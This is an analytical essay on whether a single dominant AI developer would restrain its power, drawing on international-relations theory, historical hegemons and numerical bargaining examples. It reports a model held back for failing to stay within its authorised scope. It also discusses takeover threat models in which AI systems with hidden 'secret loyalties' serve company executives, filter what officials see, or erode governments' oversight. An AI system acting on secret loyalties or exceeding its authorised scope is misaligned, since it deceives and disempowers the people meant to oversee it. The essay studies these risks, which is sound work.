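# Whether a single dominant AI developer would restrain its own use of power

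## What a dominant AI developer would be, and what restraint means

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States lead the field, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. They compete for customers and computing power, and governments can still tax them, regulate them or shut them down. Some researchers doubt that this will last. They argue that once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, a single company or state-backed project could pull so far ahead that nobody else could check it. Would it then leave its power unused, or impose its will on others? Historians and political theorists have long asked much the same question about empires, great powers and chartered trading companies, and psychologists have studied how power affects the people who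 hold it.

### What counts as dominance

A dominant developer is an AI developer whose lead is so large that no rival, government or coalition could stop it without consequences they would find unacceptable. The consequences matter because a government can nearly always do something, up to bombing a data centre, but may decide against it if its own hospitals and air defences depend on that data centre.

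Commercial success is different from dominance in this sense. A market leader's customers can still go elsewhere, and even a monopolist must answer to courts and tax authorities. Two firms in the AI supply chain are already close to being monopolists. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, and Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026. Neither could simply defy the governments whose laws bind it. Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Controlling a component gives a firm that ability only in narrow matters.

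"Hegemon" and "empire" come from the study of international politics and describe a strong actor's relationship to weaker ones. A hegemon is strong enough to set the rules for others who remain formally independent. It is benign if its rules leave the others better off than they would be without it, and predatory if it takes more from them than it provides. In an empire, one centre rules other societies that lack effective independence, and each is tied to it on separate terms. Dominance is a capacity, so a developer could be dominant without becoming either. It would be a hegemon if it wrote the world's rules for AI and left governments in office, but it would be running an empire if it dealt with each country separately, on terms that none could refuse.

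The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" sets a higher bar, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests this might involve the ability to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work). Forethought describes this list as speculative. A developer could be dominant with a much smaller lead. If a government depended on one company's systems for its defence and most of its tax revenue, the company might be unstoppable in practice even if it could not conquer anyone.

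Forethought considers a private company the least likely actor to get that far, because its own government starts with much greater force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. A state-led project does not face that check, but other countries could still press it to share its models by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

### How a lead of a few months could grow

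At the present speed of AI progress, a lead of a few months gives a company better products and not much else. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why such a lead could come to matter much more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Suppose that AI systems then take over AI research and progress speeds up greatly as each improved system helps build the next, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. The first company to get there would spend its few months of lead moving at the new speed while its rivals still moved at the old one, so its lead in capability would grow many times over even though its lead in time stayed the same.

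To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and A's progress becomes ten times as fast on the day its systems take over its research. When B reaches the same point three months later, A has done work that would have taken 3 × 10 = 30 months at the old pace. Measured at that pace, A's lead has grown from three months to two and a half years.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, thirty months of progress is 35 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

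Once B has sped up too, both developers move at ten times the old pace and the gap stops widening. If progress then hit a ceiling, B would reach it three months after A. For its dominance to last, A must either use those months to do something with lasting effect, such as making governments depend on its systems or slowing B down, or keep accelerating, so that a three-month lead amounts to a growing gap in capability.

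Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold. Forethought says the outcome depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it continues, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Cotra claims only "a good chance" and ties it to the speed of the take-off. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, allows that the explosion might never come, or might fizzle out and let the laggards catch up. Some evidence suggests that systems are approaching the starting point. The commentator Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. That is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and it does not measure how much research has sped up. OpenAI also sells the model, so customers can use its capabilities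 too.

Cotra sees two ways a company with a large technical lead could gain power over a state. It could sell its AI systems to the police and the armed forces until neither could function without them. If those systems were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could instead keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the military. To counter these two routes, she proposes laws that require developers to sell the models they use internally and to train those models to obey the law.

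### The gap today

No developer is dominant now. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, as 80,000 Hours points out, and the technical lead changes often. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. From then until about June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

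The count refers to models, and only about half of the changes on Epoch AI's list of record-holders passed the lead to a different company. OpenAI held the lead without a break from December 2025 to June 2026. Even in that half-year, its nearest competitor was never more than six points behind, or about five months of progress at the current rate. Claude Fable 5 then went ahead by 0.8 points, which is about three weeks of progress and well inside the margin of error.

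Newer figures come from two other measures, the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) and the rankings on Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. The index scores for mid-November come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Arena rankings come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and, for late November, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

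| Date (2026) | Measure | First place | Best model of the next company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Arena, overall | Anthropic, 1,503 | xAI, 1,495 | Stanford HAI |
| 27 October | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | Artificial Analysis |
| 17 November | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 62 | PYMNTS, Artificial Analysis |
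| 23–29 November | Arena, overall | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1,527 | Muse Wonder (Meta), 1,512 | IT之家 |
| 23–29 November | Arena, front-end coding | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1,822 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1,769 | IT之家 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place and lost it between the two Artificial Analysis dates. At the start of August, Google's best model on Epoch AI's list was at a level OpenAI had passed nearly eight months earlier. By November, Google briefly led a major index, though on a different measure. At today's pace, a company can make up a lag of nearly eight months.

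The followers are also close behind. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. But all these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies already use some models they have not released, so a private lead could be larger than the figures suggest.

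### Restraint and constraint

A developer shows restraint when it leaves unused a power it could use without much loss to itself, and it is constrained when it holds back because others would stop or punish it. The two look the same to an observer because the developer doesn't act in either case.

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motives from its restraint. In late September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. It also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company would have done the same if it cared about safety, feared public scrutiny after a series of security incidents, or thought the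 model would disappoint its customers. OpenAI also still faced competition when it released the successor on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

To distinguish self-restraint from external constraint, we would need to see what an actor does when it could get away with more, such as when it acts in secret or after a rival has collapsed. AI companies offer little evidence of this kind as long as none of them is dominant. A company that behaves well under competition and law may be restraining itself, but those pressures alone would produce the same behaviour.

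Restraint also differs from benevolence. A benign hegemon may use its power constantly, to keep the peace or fund public goods, while a restrained developer may hold back from actions that would have helped people.

### What a dominant developer could do with its position

Extracting wealth is the most familiar misuse of power. If one developer's AI did most of the work in an economy, workers and other firms would lose their bargaining power, and governments and industries that relied on its services would have to accept its terms. The developer would be extracting wealth if it charged more because buyers had no alternative. High profits alone would not show this, since a better product also earns them. A restrained developer would charge roughly what it could in a competitive market, and it would pay its taxes even though it had the power to refuse.

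A dominant developer might be able to coerce governments without an army, by threatening to withdraw an indispensable service or through what 80,000 Hours calls secret loyalties, where AI systems appear to work as intended while serving somebody else. In the organisation's invented scenario for the 2030s, executives of two AI companies could seize control of the American government's AI council but don't need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals and filter the information that reaches the other members. Few people would call this restraint, even though the executives don't use force, so the term has to cover influence as well. A restrained developer would obey laws it could defy, leave military systems under the lawful chain of command, and let outsiders check the information its systems give officials.

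The third misuse, making one's position permanent, is arguably the gravest because it removes the chance to correct the other two. Rulers and company heads have always depended on officers, officials, boards and workers who could desert them. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken that dependence by replacing such people with loyal systems, and how values built into those systems could persist after the leader who chose them had died. A developer could also sabotage anyone who tried to catch up. Restraint would mean leaving rivals free to catch up, or giving power back, for instance by publishing the models or handing them to elected leaders. Forethought observes that in an intelligence explosion, the project itself would choose whether to do this. The note recommends a governing arrangement with an end date, after which the parties must renegotiate, as the countries behind the satellite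 organisation Intelsat once did. This misuse, too, can be hard to recognise, because a developer that blocks its rivals may say, and may believe, that it is protecting the world from dangerous AI.

### Six answers

Some people expect a dominant AI developer to restrain itself, because a power that keeps to rules wins willing cooperation, which takes less effort to secure than forced compliance. Others hold the old view that anyone with unchecked power eventually abuses it. A third group thinks it matters who holds the power. Some of them expect a company to rule worse than a state, since it has owners to enrich and no citizens to answer to, while others expect a company to be easier to restrain, since it has no army and operates under some state's laws. Another view is that secure power would improve its holder, who would no longer have rivals to fear. Still others argue that nobody should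 hold such power, because people who live at another's mercy are unfree even if their master is kind.

These answers differ on three questions. The first is whether a dominant developer would still need workers, soldiers or customers who could refuse it. The second is whether anyone could bind it before it became dominant, with promises or laws that would still hold afterwards. The third is whether powerful actors that held back in the past, as the United States did while it alone had nuclear weapons, chose to or were forced to.

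## The case that restraint pays a dominant power

Selfish leaders sometimes provide things that benefit everyone. The best-known explanation in international relations is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the world economy is most open and stable when one state dominates it. Webb and Krasner (1989) described it in *Hegemonic stability theory* as the leading American approach to economic relations among the rich capitalist countries after 1945. If the same reasoning held for AI, a dominant developer might treat the rest of the world well out of self-interest, whatever its leaders' character.

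### Why a leader would pay for everyone

The theory goes back to *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was steadying the world economy. Britain had done so before 1914 but no longer had the money, and the United States, which did, was unwilling to take over. The job included buying other countries' goods when demand collapsed, lending abroad when private lenders stopped, and supplying cash in a banking panic.

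A stable world economy is close to a public good. One country can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude a country that has not contributed. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to contribute. Kindleberger's solution was a leader so large that it would gain on balance even if it maintained stability alone.

Suppose a public good costs 10 a year and is worth 12 to the leader and 1 to each of the world's twenty other countries. None of the twenty would spend 10 to gain 1, and each hopes the others will fund it jointly without its help. The leader funds it and is 2 better off. The others gain 20 without paying, so they receive 20 of the 22 units of net gain, although the leader acted only in its own interest.

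### The leader can also send a bill

The political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory has a "benevolent" version, in which the leader provides a public good and the others enjoy it, and a "coercive" version, in which the leader makes them contribute. The political scientist Robert Gilpin had described how a leader could do this in 1981. As Lanoszka (2011) explains in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, Gilpin's leader could provide the good alone, but it is also strong enough to tax the others for it, much as a government would, and to share out the benefits in its own favour.

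With the same numbers, the leader's choices look like this:

| Leader charges the others | Leader's net gain | Others' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 22 | 0 |
| 25 | 27 | −5 |

If the leader charges 20, it takes the entire benefit and the others are where they would have been without the good. If it charges more, it is a predatory hegemon. Any charge below 20 leaves the others better off, so a leader that charged 19 would still count as benign, though hardly as restrained. Kindleberger's reasoning explains why the leader supplies the good in every row of the table, but it gives the leader no reason to choose the first row.

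The leader might tax the others lightly so that they grow and have more to tax later, an idea the economist Mancur Olson developed for self-interested rulers. Gilpin thought providing public goods helps make a leader's power acceptable. But according to Lanoszka, Snidal found the motive unclear. A country that pays only because it fears punishment has not accepted the leader's power.

A leader can collect payment more easily for goods it can withhold, because it can simply charge for them. It cannot withhold a true public good from countries that refuse to pay, so it has to threaten them with something else, such as a trade embargo or an invasion.

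A supplier of AI can withhold access to it. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), warns that developers could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A dominant developer could therefore put heavy pressure on other states without an army. Some of what it might provide would still be a public good in the strict sense. If its systems stopped an engineered pandemic or somebody else's dangerous AI, they would also protect countries that had paid nothing. Kindleberger's logic applies best here, because a developer with a great deal to lose from a catastrophe would pay to prevent one even if nobody else helped.

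Snidal also questioned the theory's assumption that the other countries cannot organise themselves without a dominant leader. Suppose the leader shrinks and the others grow, until the good is worth 8 to the leader and 24 to them. No country would now pay the full 10 alone, so on Kindleberger's reasoning the good should disappear. But if the countries can agree to share the cost, with the leader paying 4 and the others 6, the leader gains 4 and the others gain 18. The others' gain is slightly less than the 20 they had when the leader paid for everything, but far more than they kept when it charged them in full. Snidal used formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave the world as a whole better off, with a fairer distribution.

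### How a victor gains by accepting limits

In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) looks for a reason why a leading power would demand less than it could by studying states that have just won a great war. The winner suddenly has much more power than before. It can dominate the other states, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

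In the third case, the weaker states fear that the winner will exploit or desert them, which gives them a reason to arm, combine against it or keep their distance. To reassure them, the winner joins institutions that limit how it may use its power and give the others a say. The weaker states join too, which commits them to rules that suit the winner. Because they now comply willingly, the winner spends less on threats and policing. Established institutions are also hard to replace, so the favourable rules remain after the winner's power has faded. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint and likens the result to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election if it knows that the winner cannot use office to ruin it.

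The earlier figures help to show when this is a good deal for the leader. Say that it could extract the full 20 a year by force, at a cost of 6 a year for enforcement, and so clear 14. Or it could settle for agreed contributions of 9, which the others pay without enforcement because they still keep 11. (The leader supplies the good in both cases, so its cost makes no difference to the comparison.)

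In a single year, force brings the leader 14 and agreement brings it 9. But suppose the leader's superiority lasts five years, after which its threats no longer work, while the agreed contributions continue for fifteen. Force then brings in 5 × 14 = 70 in total, and agreement brings in 15 × 9 = 135. If the superiority lasted all fifteen years, force would bring in 210, and the leader would gain more by dominating. Even then, agreement would bring in more if resistance pushed the cost of enforcement above 11 a year, because force would net less than 9 a year.

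Ikenberry expects such bargains to come more easily when the winner is very far ahead, since it can more easily give up immediate gains and the others have more to fear. He also expects them to hold better between democracies. Foreigners can see how a democratic government makes its decisions and can lobby it, so its promises are easier to believe. A company that keeps its best models secret offers much less of this reassurance, even if its home country is a democracy.

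### The institutions of 1944 to 1951

Ikenberry's main example is the United States after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO, a security treaty with Japan and other alliances in Asia. No state had ever come out of a major war so dominant, and for four of those years it alone had the atomic bomb. Its partners got military protection and access to open markets. Ikenberry's later book chapter, *Crisis of the Old Order*, describes these as services that the United States provided in a series of bargains. West Germany and Japan, its recent enemies, became its partners and eventually the largest capitalist economies after its own.

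The limits the United States accepted were real but loose. It promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, which restricted how freely it could create money. It gave every member of the United Nations a vote in the General Assembly but kept a veto in the Security Council, which makes the binding decisions. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to constrain other countries while staying as free as possible itself. It kept the gold promise for a quarter of a century, until President Nixon dropped it in 1971, when it had become too expensive.

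The IMF outlived the system of fixed exchange rates it was set up to run, and went on to lend to countries in financial crises. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane gave a general explanation of why institutions survive in this way. Hegemony often plays a large part in creating institutions, but states have reasons to keep them going afterwards. Institutions give their members information about one another and make agreements easier to reach, and maintaining one is easier than building a replacement. Keohane believed that the United States had already lost the ability to make and enforce the world's economic rules. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), he recalled that others had expected this loss to bring a new era of conflict, whereas he had argued that cooperation could continue.

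It is hard to tell how much of the postwar success came from restraint, because the Western countries also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to isolate. But he argues that if fear of the Soviet Union had held the alliance together, the alliance should have weakened after 1991, and Europe and Japan should have begun to balance against the United States. Neither happened, which he took as evidence that the institutions themselves mattered, both in *After Victory* and in his earlier article, *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998).

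Another explanation fits the same facts. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that no country balanced against the United States because it was too strong for balancing to work. If he was right, other countries went along because resistance was hopeless, and American restraint may have done little to win their acquiescence. This matters for AI because a dominant developer is by definition one that nobody can stop without unacceptable losses. Such a developer would need restraint to win acquiescence on Ikenberry's account, but not on Wohlforth's.

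Ikenberry's earlier cases are weaker. After 1815, Britain and its allies discussed a general security guarantee, but the plan failed, mainly because rulers such as Tsar Alexander of Russia could not make commitments that would bind their states. In 1919, President Wilson proposed a far more ambitious set of institutions. In Ikenberry's view, a bargain was within reach, but Wilson lost it through stubbornness and missed opportunities. Only the 1945 settlement comes close to Ikenberry's model, and one case cannot show that restraint usually benefits a dominant power.

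The order of 1945 has not stayed secure either. In a later essay, Ikenberry examined how the rise of a single superpower was changing the foundations of support for the order, though he still saw reasons for the United States to work within rules. He later wrote in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* that the order was in crisis, and American policy has since turned further against it.

### Whether a dominant developer would need the bargain

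In Ikenberry's account, the winner gives up short-term gains for longer-term ones. This trade appeals most to a leader that expects its advantage to shrink. The leader also has to want something that it can get with fewer resources from willing partners than by force. In the numerical example, domination beats agreement only if the lead lasts and coercion takes few resources. With a lead of just five years, even coercion that took no resources would yield 100, compared with 135 from agreement. Advanced AI could both prolong the lead and reduce the resources needed for coercion.

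Today's developers have good reason to expect to lose any lead they gain, since the lead in AI has changed so often. Experts disagree about whether this will continue. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey of several hundred people, mostly in North America, conducted between April and June 2026. About 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced models in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens would. Neither group expected a single leader. A developer that shared either expectation would do well to seek rules that would protect it after it lost its lead.

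*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion could remove that motive for the United States by widening its lead. A developer that saw its advantage growing every month would have no obvious reason to insure against decline. It might still do so if it doubted its forecasts, or if its leaders feared losing control of the company to someone else.

The cost of coercion could also fall once a ruler no longer depended on officials and soldiers who might desert. A reader commenting on the online essay *Will there be an AI hegemon?* (2026) argues that copies of one AI could coordinate far better than people do, which would remove a limit on how large organisations can grow. If AI systems did the monitoring and policing, enforcement in the example might cost 1 a year instead of 6. Force would then yield a net 19 a year, and its total return would overtake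 that of agreement if the lead lasted just over seven years, compared with nearly ten at the old cost.

A developer could still want things it cannot easily seize, such as legal recognition or the cooperation of scientists. It would then have a reason to bargain, but only over those things. Its self-interest would not protect governments that have no such things to offer.

If a developer's lead were growing, it would also gain by delaying an agreement, while governments would want one early, when the company still needed their electricity and the protection of their courts. Ikenberry notes the opposite case, in which weak states may refuse to commit themselves to a leader they expect to decline because they could get better terms later.

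Most writers who apply this reasoning to AI have a leading country in mind, including the developer Anthropic in *2028* (2026). In its favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. This lead attracts new partners to the United States and its allies, which enlarges the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, and so extends the lead. Anthropic also thinks talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. This agrees with Ikenberry's view that lopsided power makes bargains easier. But in this scenario the United States needs partners because China is still competing with it, so the scenario gives no reason to expect restraint from a power without competitors. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which include tighter limits on its Chinese rivals' access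 to chips.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) considers a more complete victory, in which the first country to build superintelligence uses it to stop every other AI programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. The hoped-for settlement is much like Ikenberry's. The winner promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of its AI, and in return those countries agree not to build superintelligence.

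The two bargains differ in what the weaker side contributes. After 1945 the United States wanted prosperous allies who would help to contain the Soviet Union, and it could not have produced them by force. A country able to shut down every rival programme would need nothing from its rivals in return for a promise not to interfere, and it could withdraw that promise later. *The three main doctrines* raises the further objection that any group in control of superintelligence would be powerful enough to escape political checks, so the country's own voters might be unable to hold it to the deal.

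*Will there be an AI hegemon?* also argues against trusting such a winner, because hegemons tend to abuse their power, and applies the argument to companies as well as states. It argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if it gains power faster than the others can recognise the threat and combine against it. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly but lost once their advance slowed and their enemies had time to unite. A developer pulling ahead slowly would therefore have good reason to reassure everyone else, but one pulling ahead very fast could skip the reassurance, because no coalition would form in time.

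Restraint could benefit a developer most before it becomes dominant. Governments that expect it to crush them might sabotage its data centres or go to war while they still can. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and reassurance between the United States and China as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A company in a similar position would have the same reason to reassure its rivals. But it would be holding back for fear of what they might do, and that reason would disappear once they could no longer stop it.

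## The case that unbalanced power gets abused

Many scholars of international politics belong to the realist school, which explains what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. They would say that a strong state holds back while others can hurt it, and has little reason to once they can't. On their view, a dominant AI developer's good intentions would offer the rest of the world little protection, because intentions change and nobody could do much about it if the developer's did.

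### Why realists do not rely on good intentions

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), applied this reasoning to the United States, which had then gone about ten years without a serious rival. No authority above states can make them keep their promises, so a country can never be sure that a friendly power will stay friendly. Weaker states will therefore worry about a dominant power even while it behaves with moderation, and sooner or later they will balance against it by arming themselves or joining forces. Waltz pointed out that the founders of the United States had feared unchecked power in their own government, and he saw no reason to think it safer between countries than within one.

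In Waltz's account, unbalanced power can go wrong even without a wicked ruler. While the Soviet Union existed, the United States protected its allies because this also protected itself, and they could predict what it would do. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American safety depended much less on foreign policy, which became more erratic. Waltz's example is the war in Bosnia, where the United States did little until Senator Robert Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election. Dominant powers also take on more tasks abroad than they can manage. They may sincerely believe they act for peace and justice, but they define both to their own liking. A developer convinced that it alone could be trusted with superintelligence would fit that description well.

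In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Christopher Layne disputed the view that American primacy would last because other countries could not, or need not, oppose it. Layne argued that in a world of several great powers, a country that misjudges another's intentions can still look for allies. With only one great power, it has no comparable ally to turn to, so the same mistake does far more damage. The more concentrated power becomes, the riskier it is to judge its holder by what it seems to want. Layne also doubted that a hegemon could keep its position passively. To stay ahead, it has to keep suppressing possible rivals, so it keeps expanding even if it only wants to preserve what it has. An AI developer would face strong pressure of this kind if others could catch up within months.

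Waltz and Layne both predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon rise against the United States. Layne admits that they were wrong. He explains that the likely challengers all had troubles at home, and that opposing an established hegemon is harder than stopping a rising one. Waltz maintained that his theory could predict that a balance would return, but not when. This makes the theory hard to refute, and even if it is right, people might spend thirty years under a dominant developer before a balance returns.

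Layne thought some American allies were already balancing in a quieter way, which he called leash-slipping. They did not fear an American attack, but were building up their own forces so that they could run their own foreign policy. A government does something similar if it pays for a national AI model that is worse than the leader's, so that it can manage without the leader if it has to.

### How the United States treated countries that could not resist

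Waltz found little evidence of American self-restraint over a whole century in Central America, where no other power could push back. The United States also undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, without openly using force.

For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched declassified documents and other historical records for American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She found 70 attempts, 64 of them covert. The methods ranged from secretly funding political parties to sponsoring coups and arming rebels. Only about four in ten of the covert attempts brought an American-backed government to power. Her list depends on which files have become public, so the true number of attempts may be higher.

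Secrecy makes these cases a fairly good test of restraint. Officials preferred covert methods largely because an open attack would have brought blame and a risk of escalation. When they thought they could avoid both, they often went ahead.

But the count cannot show what happens when a power has no rival, because the United States faced the Soviet Union throughout. It often interfered in a country because it feared that the country would side with the Soviets. Soviet power may have deterred an attack on the Soviet Union, but it did not protect Chile or Guatemala, and it gave Washington a reason to interfere there. A small country caught between two competing AI powers might be no safer than under a single one.

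### War in a world with one great power

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro compared how often great powers were at war when there were several of them, two, or only one. He counted each year once per great power, so two powers over 44 years make 88 great-power years.

| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war | Wars per 100 great-power years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 791 | 143 | 18% | 4.2 |
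| 1946–1989, two | 88 | 14 | 16% | 3.4 |
| 1990–2011, one | 22 | 13 | 59% | 18.2 |

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The last row describes one country over 22 years, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of its 13 years at war. The United States was also at war more often than the average great power before 1990. The wars in Korea and Vietnam alone took up about 13 of the 44 Cold War years, or 30%. Monteiro considers the period too short for a proper test and uses the cases mainly to illustrate a mechanism.

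In a world with two or more great powers, a weak state on bad terms with one of them can look to another for protection. When there is only one great power, the weak state has to protect itself. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A state in this position cannot know how long the great power will tolerate it, so it arms, and nuclear weapons would protect it best. The great power has reason to prevent this even if it only wants to keep things as they are, since it could hardly coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. It may then attack before the weapons are ready.

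Something similar could happen with AI. A government that distrusted the dominant developer would want a powerful system of its own. The developer would see that as a threat to its lead, and perhaps to everyone's safety, and would try to block the project. The two could end up in open conflict even though both only meant to protect themselves. Monteiro says his theory no longer applies once one power can control how all the others behave abroad. Under a developer that strong there might be no wars, but the absence of war would not be evidence that it treated anyone well.

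### The reply that primacy keeps the peace

William Wohlforth drew the opposite conclusion from American strength. He argued that when no other state can compete for leadership, the rivalry behind the most destructive wars disappears. He also argued that the leader can settle quarrels between other countries, because everyone knows the side it backs will win. Monteiro accepts that a world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers. In his figures, a small war also counts as much as a world war, and both world wars happened when there were several great powers.

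In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Wohlforth also objected that the realist John Mearsheimer had left out the cases in which the United States did not overreach. The same objection applies to Waltz, since a list of interventions cannot show how often a dominant power left others alone. Layne, in the same roundtable, thought that the United States had sought hegemony for over a century. If so, the Soviet collapse removed an obstacle to an ambition it already had.

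Even if Wohlforth is right about peace, a leader that nobody fights can still exploit the others. The other major powers could also protect themselves. Layne reports political scientist T. V. Paul's view that most of them put up with American primacy partly because their nuclear weapons guard them against conquest.

AI might remove the protection that nuclear deterrents give other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes an advantage that leaves those deterrents intact from a "strategic monopoly" that would cancel them, for instance by revealing where every missile submarine was. Wohlforth's evidence comes entirely from a world where the deterrents worked.

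American conduct has changed. Stephen Walt used to argue that the United States posed no significant threat to the vital interests of other major powers. In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), he argues that under President Trump it extracts concessions and displays of deference from allies as well as adversaries by exploiting their dependence on its market and military protection. Walt expects the policy to backfire as these countries make themselves less dependent.

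This supports the realist warning that intentions do not last, but it gives less support to the idea that a power abuses its position because it has no rival. The United States faced far less competition in 1995 than it does from China in 2026, yet it demanded less of its allies then.

### How empires grow without a plan

Realists mostly study how a strong state treats others that remain independent, while scholars of empire study how some states lose their independence, often without any plan for conquest. In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle traced imperial expansion to three sources of pressure. At the centre, merchants, soldiers and politicians stand to gain from expansion. On the periphery, a government may be too weak or divided to keep order, or one faction may invite the outsider in. In the wider system of states, each power fears that a competitor will take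 whatever it leaves.

Britain's occupation of Egypt in 1882 involved all three to some degree. Egypt owed large sums to European lenders, and a revolt led by an army officer seemed to threaten both the loans and the Suez Canal, Britain's route to India. Prime Minister William Gladstone, a critic of imperial expansion, sent troops and promised they would leave soon, but the last of them did not leave until 1956.

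A developer could come to govern a country in much the same way. Suppose a state with a failing tax office hands tax collection to the developer's AI systems, and later hands over its courts and border controls too. The developer accepts each contract because its investors want growth and a competitor would otherwise get the business. Ten years later, the officials who knew how to do the work have retired, and the government cannot refuse the developer anything important. Fear of competitors would fade once the developer was dominant, but investors would still want growth and weak governments would still ask for help.

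### Separate bargains with each government

*What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (Nexon and Wright, 2007) examines how an empire's centre, which rules through local intermediaries, benefits from dealing with each society on separate terms. Britain, for example, ruled India on quite different terms from Ireland or Egypt. When one independent state threatens others, they have a reason to combine against it. In an empire, divide and rule replaces this balancing, because subjects ruled on different terms have less in common to defend.

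Separate deals for access to AI could have the same effect. Imagine that ten governments each pay a developer 10 a year, and that the developer demands a tax exemption from each. The exemption is worth 3 to the developer and costs the government 3, while losing access would cost the government 25. Any government on its own will give in. If one refused, the developer could afford to cut it off and lose 10 if this frightened the other nine into conceding a total of 27. But if all ten refused together, the developer would have to give up 100 to punish them over a demand worth 30.

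The developer therefore has good reason to keep the governments apart. It could offer a discount of 5 to the first government to sign, leaving that government 2 ahead. If the contracts were confidential, the others would not know what they might have got. The developer would not need force to do this. Rome similarly exploited its cities' rivalry for status.

The comparison has limits. Several companies now sell advanced models, so a government can turn down a bad offer from one of them. Governments could also negotiate as a group, though joint refusal works only if the developer needs the revenue. Elected governments may have to defend the terms in public. Nexon and Wright note that a centre with many different bargains has trouble justifying them all to its various audiences, and a leaked contract could cause a developer the same trouble.

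Nexon and Wright also judged that the United States was, on the whole, less of an imperial power in 2007 than during the Cold War. Their judgment counts against the view that losing a rival makes a state more domineering.

### Whether AI companies already resemble empires

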